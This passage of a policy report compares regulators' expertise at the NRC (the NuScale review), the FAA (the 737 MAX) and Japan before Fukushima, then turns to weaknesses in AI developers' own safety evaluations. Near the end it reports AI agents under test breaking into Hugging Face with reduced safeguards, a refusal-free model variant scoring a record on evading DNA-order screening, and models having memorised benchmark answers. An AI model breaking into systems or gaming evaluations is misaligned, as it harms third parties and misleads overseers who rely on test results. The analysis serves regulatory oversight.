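The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 split up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975, took over regulation. The national laboratories and the job of promoting nuclear energy went to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

Congress created the Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research in the act so that the new regulator would not depend entirely on the promoters for its science. The office carries out or commissions the research that licensing requires. The NRC's leaders can shrink the office, but only Congress can abolish it.

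The NRC still hires the national laboratories for much of this work, including developing its computer codes. One code, TRACE, calculates how water, steam and heat move through a reactor during an accident. Another, MELCOR, which Sandia National Laboratories developed, models what happens once the core starts to melt. The NRC's engineers run these codes themselves, and regulators in other countries contribute money and test data in return for using them.

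A code's results depend on the experiments behind it and on the people using it. Two teams with the same code can get different answers, because each has to decide how to represent the pipes, valves and flows. NuScale Power, an Oregon company that designs small reactors, built its main accident code from one that the Idaho laboratory had developed, and TRACE draws on some of the same research. If that research contained an error, the company and the regulator could both get the same wrong answer.

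### One design, step by step

The best-documented recent design review is that of NuScale's first reactor. Each module produces 50 megawatts of electricity, about a twentieth of the output of a large plant, and up to 12 modules share a building. Water circulates through the core without pumps because hot water rises and cool water sinks. The design was the first submitted to the NRC that did not need outside electricity for safety. NuScale applied for a design certification, which allows utilities to use an approved design without reopening most safety questions at each site.

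NuScale met with NRC staff for years before it applied. In 2012 it sent them an analysis of where its design did not fit rules written for older reactors. It also submitted reports on some of its new features so that the staff could start reviewing them early.

NuScale applied to the NRC for certification of its reactor design at the end of December 2016. The application ran to 12,000 pages, according to *Lessons from NuScale's Design Certification Process*, a critique by the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power. The NRC scheduled 42 months for the review and divided the work among specialists in areas such as fuel, electrical systems and accident analysis. Each chapter of the NRC staff's evaluation covers the matching chapter of the application.

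When reviewers cannot reach a conclusion from the application, they send the applicant a formal request for more information, and the answer becomes part of the official record. The NRC proposed that NuScale reply within 30 days. NuScale asked for 60 days and met that limit about 70% of the time, according to the NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022). The late answers often concerned the hardest problems, of which the NRC was tracking 29.

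In an audit, the staff read the company's internal calculations and talk to the engineers who did them. *Human Factors Engineering*, a chapter of the NRC's final evaluation, describes two audits of how NuScale had planned the work of its control-room operators. The staff looked at extra samples of the company's analyses to see whether it had learned from other plants and industries. If reviewers want to base a finding on something they see in an audit, the company has to submit it formally. The NRC later concluded that its staff had sometimes sent formal questions when they should have done an audit first.

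**Confirmatory analysis.** The staff also ran their own calculations, and had to run more because the design kept changing. NuScale applied before it had finished testing its emergency cooling valves. Later tests led to a redesign, so the company had to do new calculations and the NRC had more to check. The staff's findings on accidents are based on the fifth revision of the application, which the NRC's *Transient and Accident Analyses* dates to 29 July 2020, only a month before the review ended.

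The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) reviews both the design and the NRC staff's work on it. In earlier reviews, it had gone through the staff's report chapter by chapter. For the later part of this review, it agreed with the staff to focus on topics that cut across chapters, including the cooling valves, the steam generators and boron dilution.

The staff published their final safety evaluation report on 28 August 2020, 41 months after the NRC accepted the application for review. The five commissioners then had to turn the approval into a formal rule, which took effect in February 2023.

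### A problem found late

Boron dilution shows why the extra layer of review can matter. NuScale's cooling water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps stop the chain reaction. In some accidents the water boils, and the steam leaves nearly all the boron behind. The steam condenses and runs back into the reactor vessel as almost pure water, which can collect in the outer channel that leads down to the bottom of the core. If a large amount of this water entered the core at once, the chain reaction could restart.

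Members of the ACRS raised the problem in meetings. According to the NRC, NuScale then wrote an internal report in February 2020 that acknowledged failures in how it had followed up its own list of important physical effects. The committee also warned the NRC that these accidents might affect NuScale's estimate of overall risk. That estimate was far below the NRC's safety limits, but a risk estimate can include only accidents that someone has identified.

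By the summer the committee still said it could not reach a final conclusion on safety until NuScale solved the problem. Nieh (2020) replied for the staff in *NuScale Area of Focus*, acknowledging the committee's viewpoint. NuScale changed the design, but Lu, an NRC reviewer, formally objected to approving the changes. *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events* (Lu, 2020) sets out his technical case. He said, among other things, that NuScale had not evaluated some of the ways the water could become diluted. His managers answered him in writing and went ahead with the approval.

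The ACRS completed its work with its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020). The report found reasonable assurance that the reactor could operate safely, but it also listed unfinished items that mattered for risk, as World Nuclear News reported in *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review*. The final rule left three other questions for whoever builds the plant: radiation shielding, possible leaks from a gas-monitoring system, and whether unstable flow could damage the steam generator tubes.

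Lu may have been wrong, and his managers had reasons for overruling him. But the NRC let him put his objection on record, so outside engineers can read at least part of the argument. The AEC took much longer to let the public hear from Rosen and Colmar.

### What the review cost

*Lessons-Learned from the Design Certification Review* (Bergman, 2021), a letter from NuScale to the NRC, gives the fullest figures on the review. Canary Media's *A small modular nuclear reactor just got US approval* also covers NuScale's labour.

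| NuScale's first design | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Company's work on the application | More than 2 million hours | Canary Media |
| Review | More than 250,000 hours | Bergman |
| Documents open to the staff | About 2 million pages | Bergman |
| Advisory committee meetings | About 40, totalling 440 hours | Bergman |
| Cost of preparing the application and the review | More than $500 million | Bergman |

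If a reviewer works about 1,600 hours a year, 250,000 hours equals about 45 people working full-time for 41 months. The NRC charged about $280 an hour in those years, so the review would have cost around $70 million, or roughly a seventh of the total. NuScale spent about eight hours preparing evidence for every hour of review, though some of that work was engineering it would have needed to do anyway.

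### After the reactor starts

A design review cannot show how well people will run the plant. In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators, confused by their instruments, sharply reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and very little radioactivity escaped.

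The AEC and the NRC had concentrated on a sudden break in a large pipe, the subject of the cooling hearings, and had paid much less attention to small faults that operators could make worse. Similar malfunctions had already happened at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together and warned the industry. The NRC then created an office to study operating experience. It also tightened operator training and testing, examined control room layouts, paid for research on small leaks and damaged fuel, and required evacuation plans for the area within ten miles of a plant.

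After the accident, the NRC also expanded its use of resident inspectors, who are NRC employees working full-time at a plant, and decided to station at least two at each site. They can go almost anywhere without notice, watch the control room, read maintenance records and check that the company has made the repairs it reports. Schuett and colleagues suggest that some AI regulators might need this kind of permanent presence. The NRC normally moves inspectors on after at most seven years so that they don't become too close to the plant's staff.

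New inspectors study reactor technology, practise on control-room simulators at a training centre in Tennessee and accompany experienced colleagues on inspections. They must then satisfy a panel of examiners before they can work alone. Qualifying usually takes up to two years, so the NRC, like the FDA, cannot quickly replace staff who leave.

The agency's staff are unusually well qualified by government standards. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) placed the agency at the 88th percentile of US federal agencies for the share of employees with doctorates. This is a rough measure of expertise, because a good inspector may have no doctorate and have learned the job on a Navy submarine.

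### Who pays

The nuclear industry pays most of the NRC's budget. A company that applies for a licence pays by the hour for the review, and operators pay an annual fee of around $5 million for each operating reactor. From 1991 Congress required the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget from fees. The share is now about 85%, because Congress pays for some work that does not benefit the companies directly.

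The NRC's staffing has followed the industry's prospects. Around 2010, when utilities were planning a new wave of reactors, the NRC had about 4,000 employees and a budget of just over $1 billion. Most of those reactors never went ahead. By 2020 the NRC had about 2,900 employees and a budget of roughly $860 million. In 2024 the budget had risen to $944 million, but the number of staff had barely changed.

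Hourly fees give an applicant a reason to submit complete evidence, since every extra question costs it money, but they also give the regulator less reason to hurry. The NRC acknowledged in its lessons-learned review that it never gave NuScale a cost estimate and didn't notice early enough that it had exceeded its internal estimates. In the last phases, managers began checking the spending every two weeks and kept to their new estimates.

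### Does the NRC make reactors too expensive?

The industry's main complaint is that the NRC spends too much effort on tiny risks. Bergman writes that NuScale had to analyse events far less likely than one in a million per reactor per year, including some that would not have damaged the core. He says the company often gave in when it disagreed with the staff, because arguing would have cost more than changing the design. But NuScale took one dispute, over a valve in the emergency cooling system, directly to the commissioners, who told the staff to rely less on strict rules when the risk did not justify them.

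The NRC accepts part of this criticism. In its review of the NuScale case, it found that specialists often did not know how much their own topic mattered to the safety of the whole reactor, so they spent too long on some minor issues. It recommended smaller teams drawn from several disciplines. It rejected NuScale's proposal for a new appeals process, saying that applicants could already take disputes to senior managers or the commissioners. It also noted that NuScale had applied before finishing important parts of the design.

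The cost of design reviews has more than quadrupled over three decades, and new rules do not explain all of the increase. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, wants reviews to take less than two years and cost less than $10 million. At the rates NuScale paid, $10 million would cover about 35,000 hours, one-seventh of the time its review took. That might be enough for a small variation on a familiar reactor, but it seems unlikely to have been enough for NuScale's first design, with its unfinished valves and the boron problem.

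The review, however, costs little compared with building a plant. The more serious criticism is that changing safety rules made construction itself more expensive. In the 1970s and after Three Mile Island, companies had to alter partly built plants while paying high interest on their loans. Some of those changes corrected real weaknesses and others probably cost more than they were worth, but companies could do little to avoid either kind.

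Regulation was only one of the nuclear industry's problems. American utilities stopped ordering reactors in 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident, as growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became more expensive. The two newest reactors at Vogtle in Georgia received their licences in 2012 but were not both in service until 2024. They cost more than $30 billion, against an expected $14 billion. The builders had started with incomplete plans and inexperienced suppliers, and the main contractor went bankrupt. The NRC contributed to some early delays because the builders needed its permission to depart from the approved design. Under a different regulator, France's Flamanville reactor was 12 years late and cost around four times the original estimate.

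NuScale's first customer, a group of utilities in the western United States, cancelled its project in 2023 after the estimated cost rose from about $5 billion to more than $9 billion. The NRC had approved the design by then, but the customer had wanted a more powerful version. This bears out Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who objected in Utility Dive in 2020 that NuScale had won approval for a different reactor from the one it planned to sell.

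The history suggests that hiring more reviewers is part of the solution to slow reviews. The AEC's delays grew when its caseload rose twelve times as fast as its staff, and drug reviews sped up after the FDA hired more people. But extra staff will not help much if managers let them spend months on questions that hardly affect safety. A regulator also needs people with the expertise to tell which questions to drop.

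### The changes since 2024

Congress tried to speed up the NRC without weakening its staff. The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024 with bipartisan support, required the agency to change its mission statement to say that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power. The act also made it easier for the NRC to hire specialists and pay them more. It cut the hourly fee the NRC charges advanced reactor developers from about $320 to about $150, with taxpayers covering the difference.

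President Trump went much further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which accused the NRC of guarding against remote risks without enough regard for the cost. It told the agency to:

- decide on new reactors within 18 months, and cap the fees for each review
- reorganise, and cut staff where it could, though it might add people who work on licences
- reduce the advisory committee to the minimum that the law requires, and confine its reviews to new or important issues
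- reconsider its limits on radiation, including the assumption that even very small doses carry some risk
- rewrite its regulations, with final rules due by 23 November 2026.

The order also created a faster route for designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense has already tested. The NRC is to examine only the new risks of commercial use and rely on the other department's work for the rest. This delegation could avoid a good deal of duplicate work, but the Department of Energy promotes nuclear power, and Congress broke up the AEC in 1974 partly because it did not trust one agency to be both promoter and regulator.

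In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a specific reason. ProPublica counted more than 400 people who had left the NRC by early 2026, equal to about one in seven of its 2024 workforce. Many had at least ten years of experience. When government funding lapsed, the NRC listed the work required by the order among the critical activities that would continue.

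Reviews have become faster. The NRC approved a more powerful NuScale design in May 2025, less than two years after accepting the application. In December 2025 its staff finished their safety evaluation of TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in about 18 months instead of the planned 27. Neither result shows that a smaller staff can do the same work. The NuScale approval came days after the executive order, and engineers at NuScale and the NRC had already been through a review of a similar reactor. TerraPower's review began a year before the order and was for a permit to build the plant, which requires less detail than a licence to run it.

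The effect on the quality of reviews is still unknown. Serious accidents are so rare that a weaker review could go unnoticed for decades, and a faster review may have left out only unimportant work. Comparing the number of design flaws that reviewers find before approval with the number found during construction or testing would be more informative. The advisory committee found the boron problem during a review that it had already narrowed to a few important topics, so a narrower review is not necessarily worse. But its members were free to choose those topics and had enough time to pursue a problem that NuScale had failed to follow up.

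## What happened where regulators leaned on the company's own tests?

The FDA and the NRC can redo at least part of a company's analysis with their own staff. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, delegates more, with the manufacturer's employees making most of the findings on its behalf. The safety record under this system was excellent until two almost new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Japan's nuclear regulator had also relied on the companies it oversaw, though less formally, before the Fukushima accident of 2011.

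An agency may have good experts who never see the evidence that matters, or who see it but lack the power to act. Recruitment does little to fix either problem, so a shortage of experts may not fully explain the two disasters.

### How the FAA delegates

The FAA has used company engineers in this way for more than 50 years. Under the older arrangement, it appointed individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created a programme that authorises whole companies, and Boeing came to appoint, pay and supervise about 1,500 representatives. They dealt with the FAA's specialists through Boeing managers, partly to save the specialists' time.

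Two official inquiries examined how delegation worked on the MAX. The FAA commissioned the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), whose team came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure produced *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Republican members called "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The House report's language is harsher, but much of its evidence consists of Boeing's and the FAA's own records, and the two inquiries largely agree about delegation.

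The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the work the FAA first kept and later delegated included safety documents for the flight-control software involved in both crashes.

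### What the FAA's engineers were not told

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one, which gave a false reading in both accidents. In the first accident, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it.

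Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so in March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a version that could move the tail surfaces much further. Hours later the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training, though a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

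Boeing's representatives, who were supposed to act for the FAA, also knew things that the agency didn't. The committee documented four cases.

| Period | What one or more representatives knew | What they told the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation, and found the result "catastrophic" | No evidence that any of the four who knew passed it on |
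| 2013 | Boeing planned to describe MCAS as part of an older system, to avoid extra certification work and pilot training | No evidence that the representative who agreed to the plan passed it on |
| 2016 | MCAS might activate repeatedly, or act on bad sensor data | The representative raised this inside Boeing but not with the FAA |
| 2017–18 | Boeing was delivering aircraft whose warning of a disagreement between the sensors did not work | Nothing |

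Not all of this broke the FAA's rules. Boeing did not have to report the simulator result, for example, even though federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that an FAA engineer could not have learned from the certification documents how MCAS was built, which signals it used or how far it could move the tail. Boeing was certifying the MAX as a new version of an existing aircraft, so it mostly revised old documents, and the description of MCAS was split across several of them. Some of these did not mention the low-speed version. Boeing's analysis of possible failures reached the FAA as a summary, too late to influence the design, and the assumptions behind it stayed in internal papers.

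A specialist might have questioned one of Boeing's calculations. Boeing had rated an MCAS failure as "hazardous", so it had to show a probability no higher than one in 10 million. It multiplied the system's chance of failing by a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in the relevant conditions. With that factor, a system that failed once in 10,000 would still pass. The review said that this was not the industry's standard approach and that, in its view, the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests.

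### Would more engineers have caught it?

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 employees. Of these, 24 were engineers, and only six of the engineers were senior. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new to the work. The FAA as a whole had very few specialists in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines, although Boeing's safety argument for MCAS depended on how quickly pilots would react.

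PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported that the FAA "lacked the expertise to understand" MCAS, the software that could push the plane's nose down. The Joint Authorities Technical Review is more cautious, saying that the FAA office "may not" have had enough engineers and putting at least as much weight on how little they knew about MCAS. It adds that the design would probably have been safer if the FAA had been more involved. A competent engineer would not have needed rare skills to ask why MCAS depended on one sensor. In 2015, a Boeing representative raised the danger of a single sensor failing.

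The shortage still helped cause the FAA's ignorance of the design, because an office with too few engineers delegates more work and then sees less of the design itself. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had no thorough way to work out how many people it needed to oversee delegation, and that its inspectors often reported paperwork errors rather than serious hazards. Two years later, unions representing FAA staff warned that a planned reorganisation would cut engineers' role in overseeing certification by 60%, and that audits after the fact were unlikely to find unsafe designs.

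FAA engineers can miss flaws in a company's analysis even when they read it themselves. In 2013 regulators grounded another new Boeing aircraft, the 787, after two battery failures. Accident investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire, and that the FAA had reviewed the assessment without noticing the omission.

Lack of authority is harder to connect to the MCAS design. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for the 787. In a 2020 survey, 56% of the FAA's certification staff said that outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. But nobody overruled FAA engineers on MCAS before certification, because the engineers didn't know enough about it to object.

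Only Boeing's representatives had both the expertise and the information, and they had little independence. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A representative with a problem had to try to resolve it inside the company first. Boeing allowed direct contact with FAA engineers only on narrow technical questions and required a written summary afterwards.

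By the time of the second crash, the FAA knew about MCAS, so a lack of information cannot explain why it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Nine days after the first crash, the agency had ordered new instructions for pilots. In December 2018, its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The Ethiopian Airlines crash followed three months later.

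### How much of the delegation came back

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and they face penalties if they conceal safety-critical information. The FAA has to check a company's assumptions about pilots' behaviour before it delegates work on critical new features. It also approves each representative and assigns them FAA advisers, and the company may not interfere with the representatives' work. These changes deal mainly with information and independence, but the act also authorised money for more specialists, which Congress has to provide each year.

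Congress kept delegation and has since relaxed at least one of the new rules. The FAA had allowed Boeing to leave a modern crew-alerting system off the MAX because of the cost. The 2020 act barred the FAA from certifying aircraft without such a system, starting two years later, but in 2022 Congress exempted two further versions of the MAX in return for other safety improvements.

The FAA also delegates a later step, the inspection of each finished aircraft before it goes to an airline. It took this task back from Boeing for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because Boeing's factory had not refitted four bolts, and the FAA limited the company's production. A month later, a group of experts requested by Congress in the 2020 act reported that Boeing had made retaliation against its representatives harder but not impossible.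 For example, the company still influenced their pay.

The FAA has since restored some of Boeing's role. In May 2025 it renewed for three years the company's authority to act on its behalf. In late September it began letting Boeing issue the final certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft again, in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors doing the others. Alternating lets the agency compare Boeing's inspections with its own, a comparison it lacked during MCAS's certification.

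### Japan before Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, most of which stood 10 metres above the sea. The water flooded the electrical equipment and emergency generators, and three reactor cores melted. In July 2012 an independent commission set up by Japan's parliament and chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa concluded that the disaster was man-made, and that the regulators had been too close to the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

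The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials typically moved to another post after a few years, often elsewhere in the ministry, so few had time to become specialists. The agency could call on a separate technical organisation with several hundred employees, but the officials making the decisions often knew less than the companies.

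For example, the commission found that in the early 1990s a second government body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, decided that plants did not need to prepare for a long loss of all electrical power. It then asked the power companies to write the justification. Fukushima Daiichi lost almost all of its power about twenty years later.

TEPCO also held back information. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, while the company was using a height of less than six metres. Managers asked for more research, and the company did not give the agency the 15.7-metre figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the accident.

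But the agency already knew from a 2006 study, carried out with the companies, that a tsunami higher than the site could cut off all power. In 2009 Yukinobu Okamura, a geologist on one of its review panels, asked why TEPCO had not taken account of a huge tsunami that struck the same coast in 869. The agency accepted TEPCO's interim safety report anyway and left the question for later. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the NRC had ordered American plants to prepare for the loss of large areas of a site. It described these measures to the Japanese agency, which did not pass them on to the companies. The Kurokawa commission thought the measures might have prevented the accident.

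Weak authority played a larger part in these failures than in those at Boeing. Japanese law gave the agency no clear power to make existing reactors meet new standards, and the government had left precautions against severe accidents to the companies. The agency also feared that stricter rules would imply that existing plants were unsafe and so help citizens who were suing to close them. Okamura was an expert with the right information, but he could only advise. Under the same law and ministry, a larger staff of geologists might only have produced more warnings.

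In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent five-member commission. It began with fewer than 500 staff, many from the old agency, and reached about 1,000 in 2014 when it absorbed the technical organisation. A new law let it apply new standards to old reactors. The law also restricted the return of staff to ministries that promote nuclear power, so that strict decisions would be less likely to damage their careers.

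The new authority soon became much tougher, well before it could have trained a new generation of specialists. No reactor could restart without passing its review, and in 2024 it rejected one for the first time, at the Tsuruga plant, because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor. During that review, its staff noticed that the company had rewritten some of its geological data. But the authority still had a staffing problem in 2016, when experts sent by the International Atomic Energy Agency advised it to recruit and train more competent staff and to improve its inspections. Public anger after Fukushima must also have made it easier to be strict.

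### How companies can steer a regulator through information

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure and the Kurokawa commission both blamed regulatory capture. Daniel Carpenter, who studied the FDA's deadlines, and the historian David Moss set a demanding test for proving it in their 2013 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Anyone who claims capture should say what the public interest required and show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this. They also distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, in which regulation still helps but less than it should.

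The FAA is a case of weak capture at most, since few people would rather fly on uncertified aircraft. The notes of Boeing's 2013 meeting are good evidence of intent, because they include a warning that calling MCAS new could bring "a greater certification and training impact". Many of the other failures could have come from poor communication.

von Knebel, in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, describes several ways in which capture can work. One is to share only selected evidence. Everything a company submits may be true, as a summary of a failure analysis can be, while the result that would change the regulator's mind stays in a file. An expert who reads only the submission is almost as badly placed as a generalist. The regulator needs a right to the underlying records, or a legal duty on the company to disclose bad results, as well as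 staff who know what to look for.

A company can also submit too much. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner called this information capture in 2010. She argued that American agencies have to consider everything they receive when they write a rule, because a court may overturn it if they ignore an important comment. Companies therefore have little reason to be brief, and groups without paid experts drop out because they can't keep up. This can happen without anyone intending it. The description of MCAS was scattered partly because of the practice of revising old documents, but it was as hard to follow as a deliberately confusing one. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA refuse descriptions split up in this way, which would cost the agency very little and require no new staff.

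Officials may also come to see a problem as the industry does. Von Knebel lists three ways this can happen: officials see company staff as part of their own group, defer to people with higher status, or want to protect a friendly working relationship. Industry views can also reach officials through technical methods. In Japan, the standard method for estimating tsunami heights came from a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. Power company employees held many of the committee's seats, and the companies paid for its research. An official who applied the method carefully could reach the industry's answer without any contact with the industry. Expertise alone does little to prevent this, because the experts may all have learned from the same people.

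The brief's account of Boeing is less reliable. It says the FAA increasingly depended on fees from manufacturers, but the FAA gets most of its money from Congress and taxes on tickets and fuel. Boeing had influence over the agency without controlling its budget.

### The case for delegation

Aviation authorities around the world delegate certification work to manufacturers, for good reasons. An engineer who has spent years on a flight-control system knows it better than a visiting official can. Certifying a modern airliner requires thousands of findings, most of them routine, and an agency that made them all itself would need far more staff or much more time. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

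U.S. airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while operating more than 10 million flights a year. It is hard to call a system with that record generally reckless. The Joint Authorities Technical Review says that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the agency remains properly involved.

The record is weaker evidence for delegation as Boeing practised it by the time of the MAX. Most of those flights used aircraft that regulators certified before 2009, when the 2005 programme came fully into force. Until then, company engineers had closer contact with the FAA. Pilot training, air traffic control and maintenance also deserve much of the credit. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure examined two new Boeing models from the later period, and regulators grounded both, although the committee accepts that delegation did not cause all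 of their problems.

Delegation seems to have worked best when the FAA kept the unfamiliar questions for itself. That requires the agency to hear about every important change early enough to recognise what is unfamiliar. Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS new, because a military tanker already used a version of it, and the FAA did not know enough to disagree. The agency also needs enough senior engineers to take work back, rather than delegating whatever it has no time to do. The company's representatives must also be able to call an FAA engineer without asking a manager first.

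Aviation had another advantage because mistakes tend to be discovered. After an accident, independent investigators recover the flight recorders and publish what they find, and airlines report most faults long before they could cause an accident. Delegation is safer when someone outside the company will soon discover that a finding was wrong. Japan's nuclear agency had no such check on TEPCO's estimate of the largest possible tsunami, because the last tsunami comparable to the one in 2011 had come more than a thousand years earlier.

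## What can go wrong if AI developers' own evaluations are the evidence?

An AI developer chooses most of the tests in its safety submission, runs them and scores them. Even an honest developer can make mistakes at each stage. Many make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is, though some do the opposite.

### Choosing the test and the threshold

A developer first has to decide which abilities would be dangerous and how to test for them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models, including the most capable, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI rated Sol High for cybersecurity, below its top level, Critical. In OpenAI's tests, Sol could find weaknesses and build parts of an attack, but could not complete an attack on a well-defended target by itself.

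The card is dated 9 July 2026. Two days later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing began to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that carries out a task on its own, using tools such as a command line.) Some of the agents ran on Sol, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model was mainly responsible. The agents were also running with reduced safeguards, so the break-in does not prove that OpenAI rated Sol wrongly.

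What a developer's evaluation can find depends heavily on the choice of test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that hundreds of agents had shared their discoveries and reached milestones that none could have reached alone. A test of one agent at a time cannot measure such collaboration, however carefully the developer runs it.

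### Drawing out the full ability

An evaluation can miss an ability completely if the testers don't get the model to use it. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, the biosecurity group SecureBio tested whether the model could design genetic sequences that get past the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. The version OpenAI planned to release refused. A version without trained refusals set a new record on the same test, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, although its method would be inconvenient in practice.

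The refusal is evidence that the safeguards work, and the record score shows what an attacker might gain by getting around them. A tester who had only the release version would have learned nothing about the underlying ability. Outside testers have to ask the developer for a version without refusals, which the developer can make at any time.

### Paying for enough computing

Agents solve hard problems through long trial and error, so a tester has to decide when to stop them, usually by limiting the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). In July 2026, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that for about 8% of the tasks in its cybersecurity suite, agents succeeded only when they could use at least 10 million tokens. Some tasks took up to 50 million.

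UK AISI also measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The best models had a horizon of about two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. The institute had used the lower limit for its earlier estimates and acknowledged at the time that this understated what the models could do.

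A tight token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, which tend to matter most for safety. One of the institute's tests, The Last Ones, simulates a network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a fixed limit can hide progress from one model to the next.

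*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind much of this work, reports more mixed results. It ran up to 12 models on seven sets of tests, with higher token limits, summaries of earlier work to save space, and repeated answers allowed. Higher limits helped a good deal in mathematics and cybersecurity, but on a set of medical questions every model stopped improving within the usual limit. In the cybersecurity tests, the software signalled when a model had succeeded, which a real attacker may not always know.

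A developer can deal with this by reporting how the score changes as the model does more work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card, for example, shows results at several levels of reasoning effort. Cost is the harder problem. UK AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's, so a regulator with a small budget would also be tempted to stop its tests early.

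### Broken questions

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects. A model has to fix a fault or add a feature, and hidden tests check its code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%), so at least 16% of the full set was faulty.

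Many of the hidden tests rejected correct answers. One required a function with a particular name that the instructions never mentioned. OpenAI also found that its own models and those from Anthropic and Google could reproduce the official solutions or details of the questions for some tasks, which means they had seen them in training. The faulty tests lower scores and the prior exposure raises them, and nobody can tell from the final score how far the two effects cancel out.

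OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that as well. Engineers judged 249 of its 731 public tasks to be broken, while a review that relied more on AI found 200. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. By then the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. That is more than the roughly 70% a model could honestly have scored if every broken task had been impossible. Some of the broken tasks were too lenient, and on others the models may have guessed or remembered what the hidden tests required.

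These were tests of ordinary programming, but OpenAI uses such results in its safety decisions and warned that flawed results could misrepresent a safety case. Finding the problem took teams of software engineers reading individual tasks, and an official who only checked the company's arithmetic would have missed it.

### Tests that the model seems to recognise

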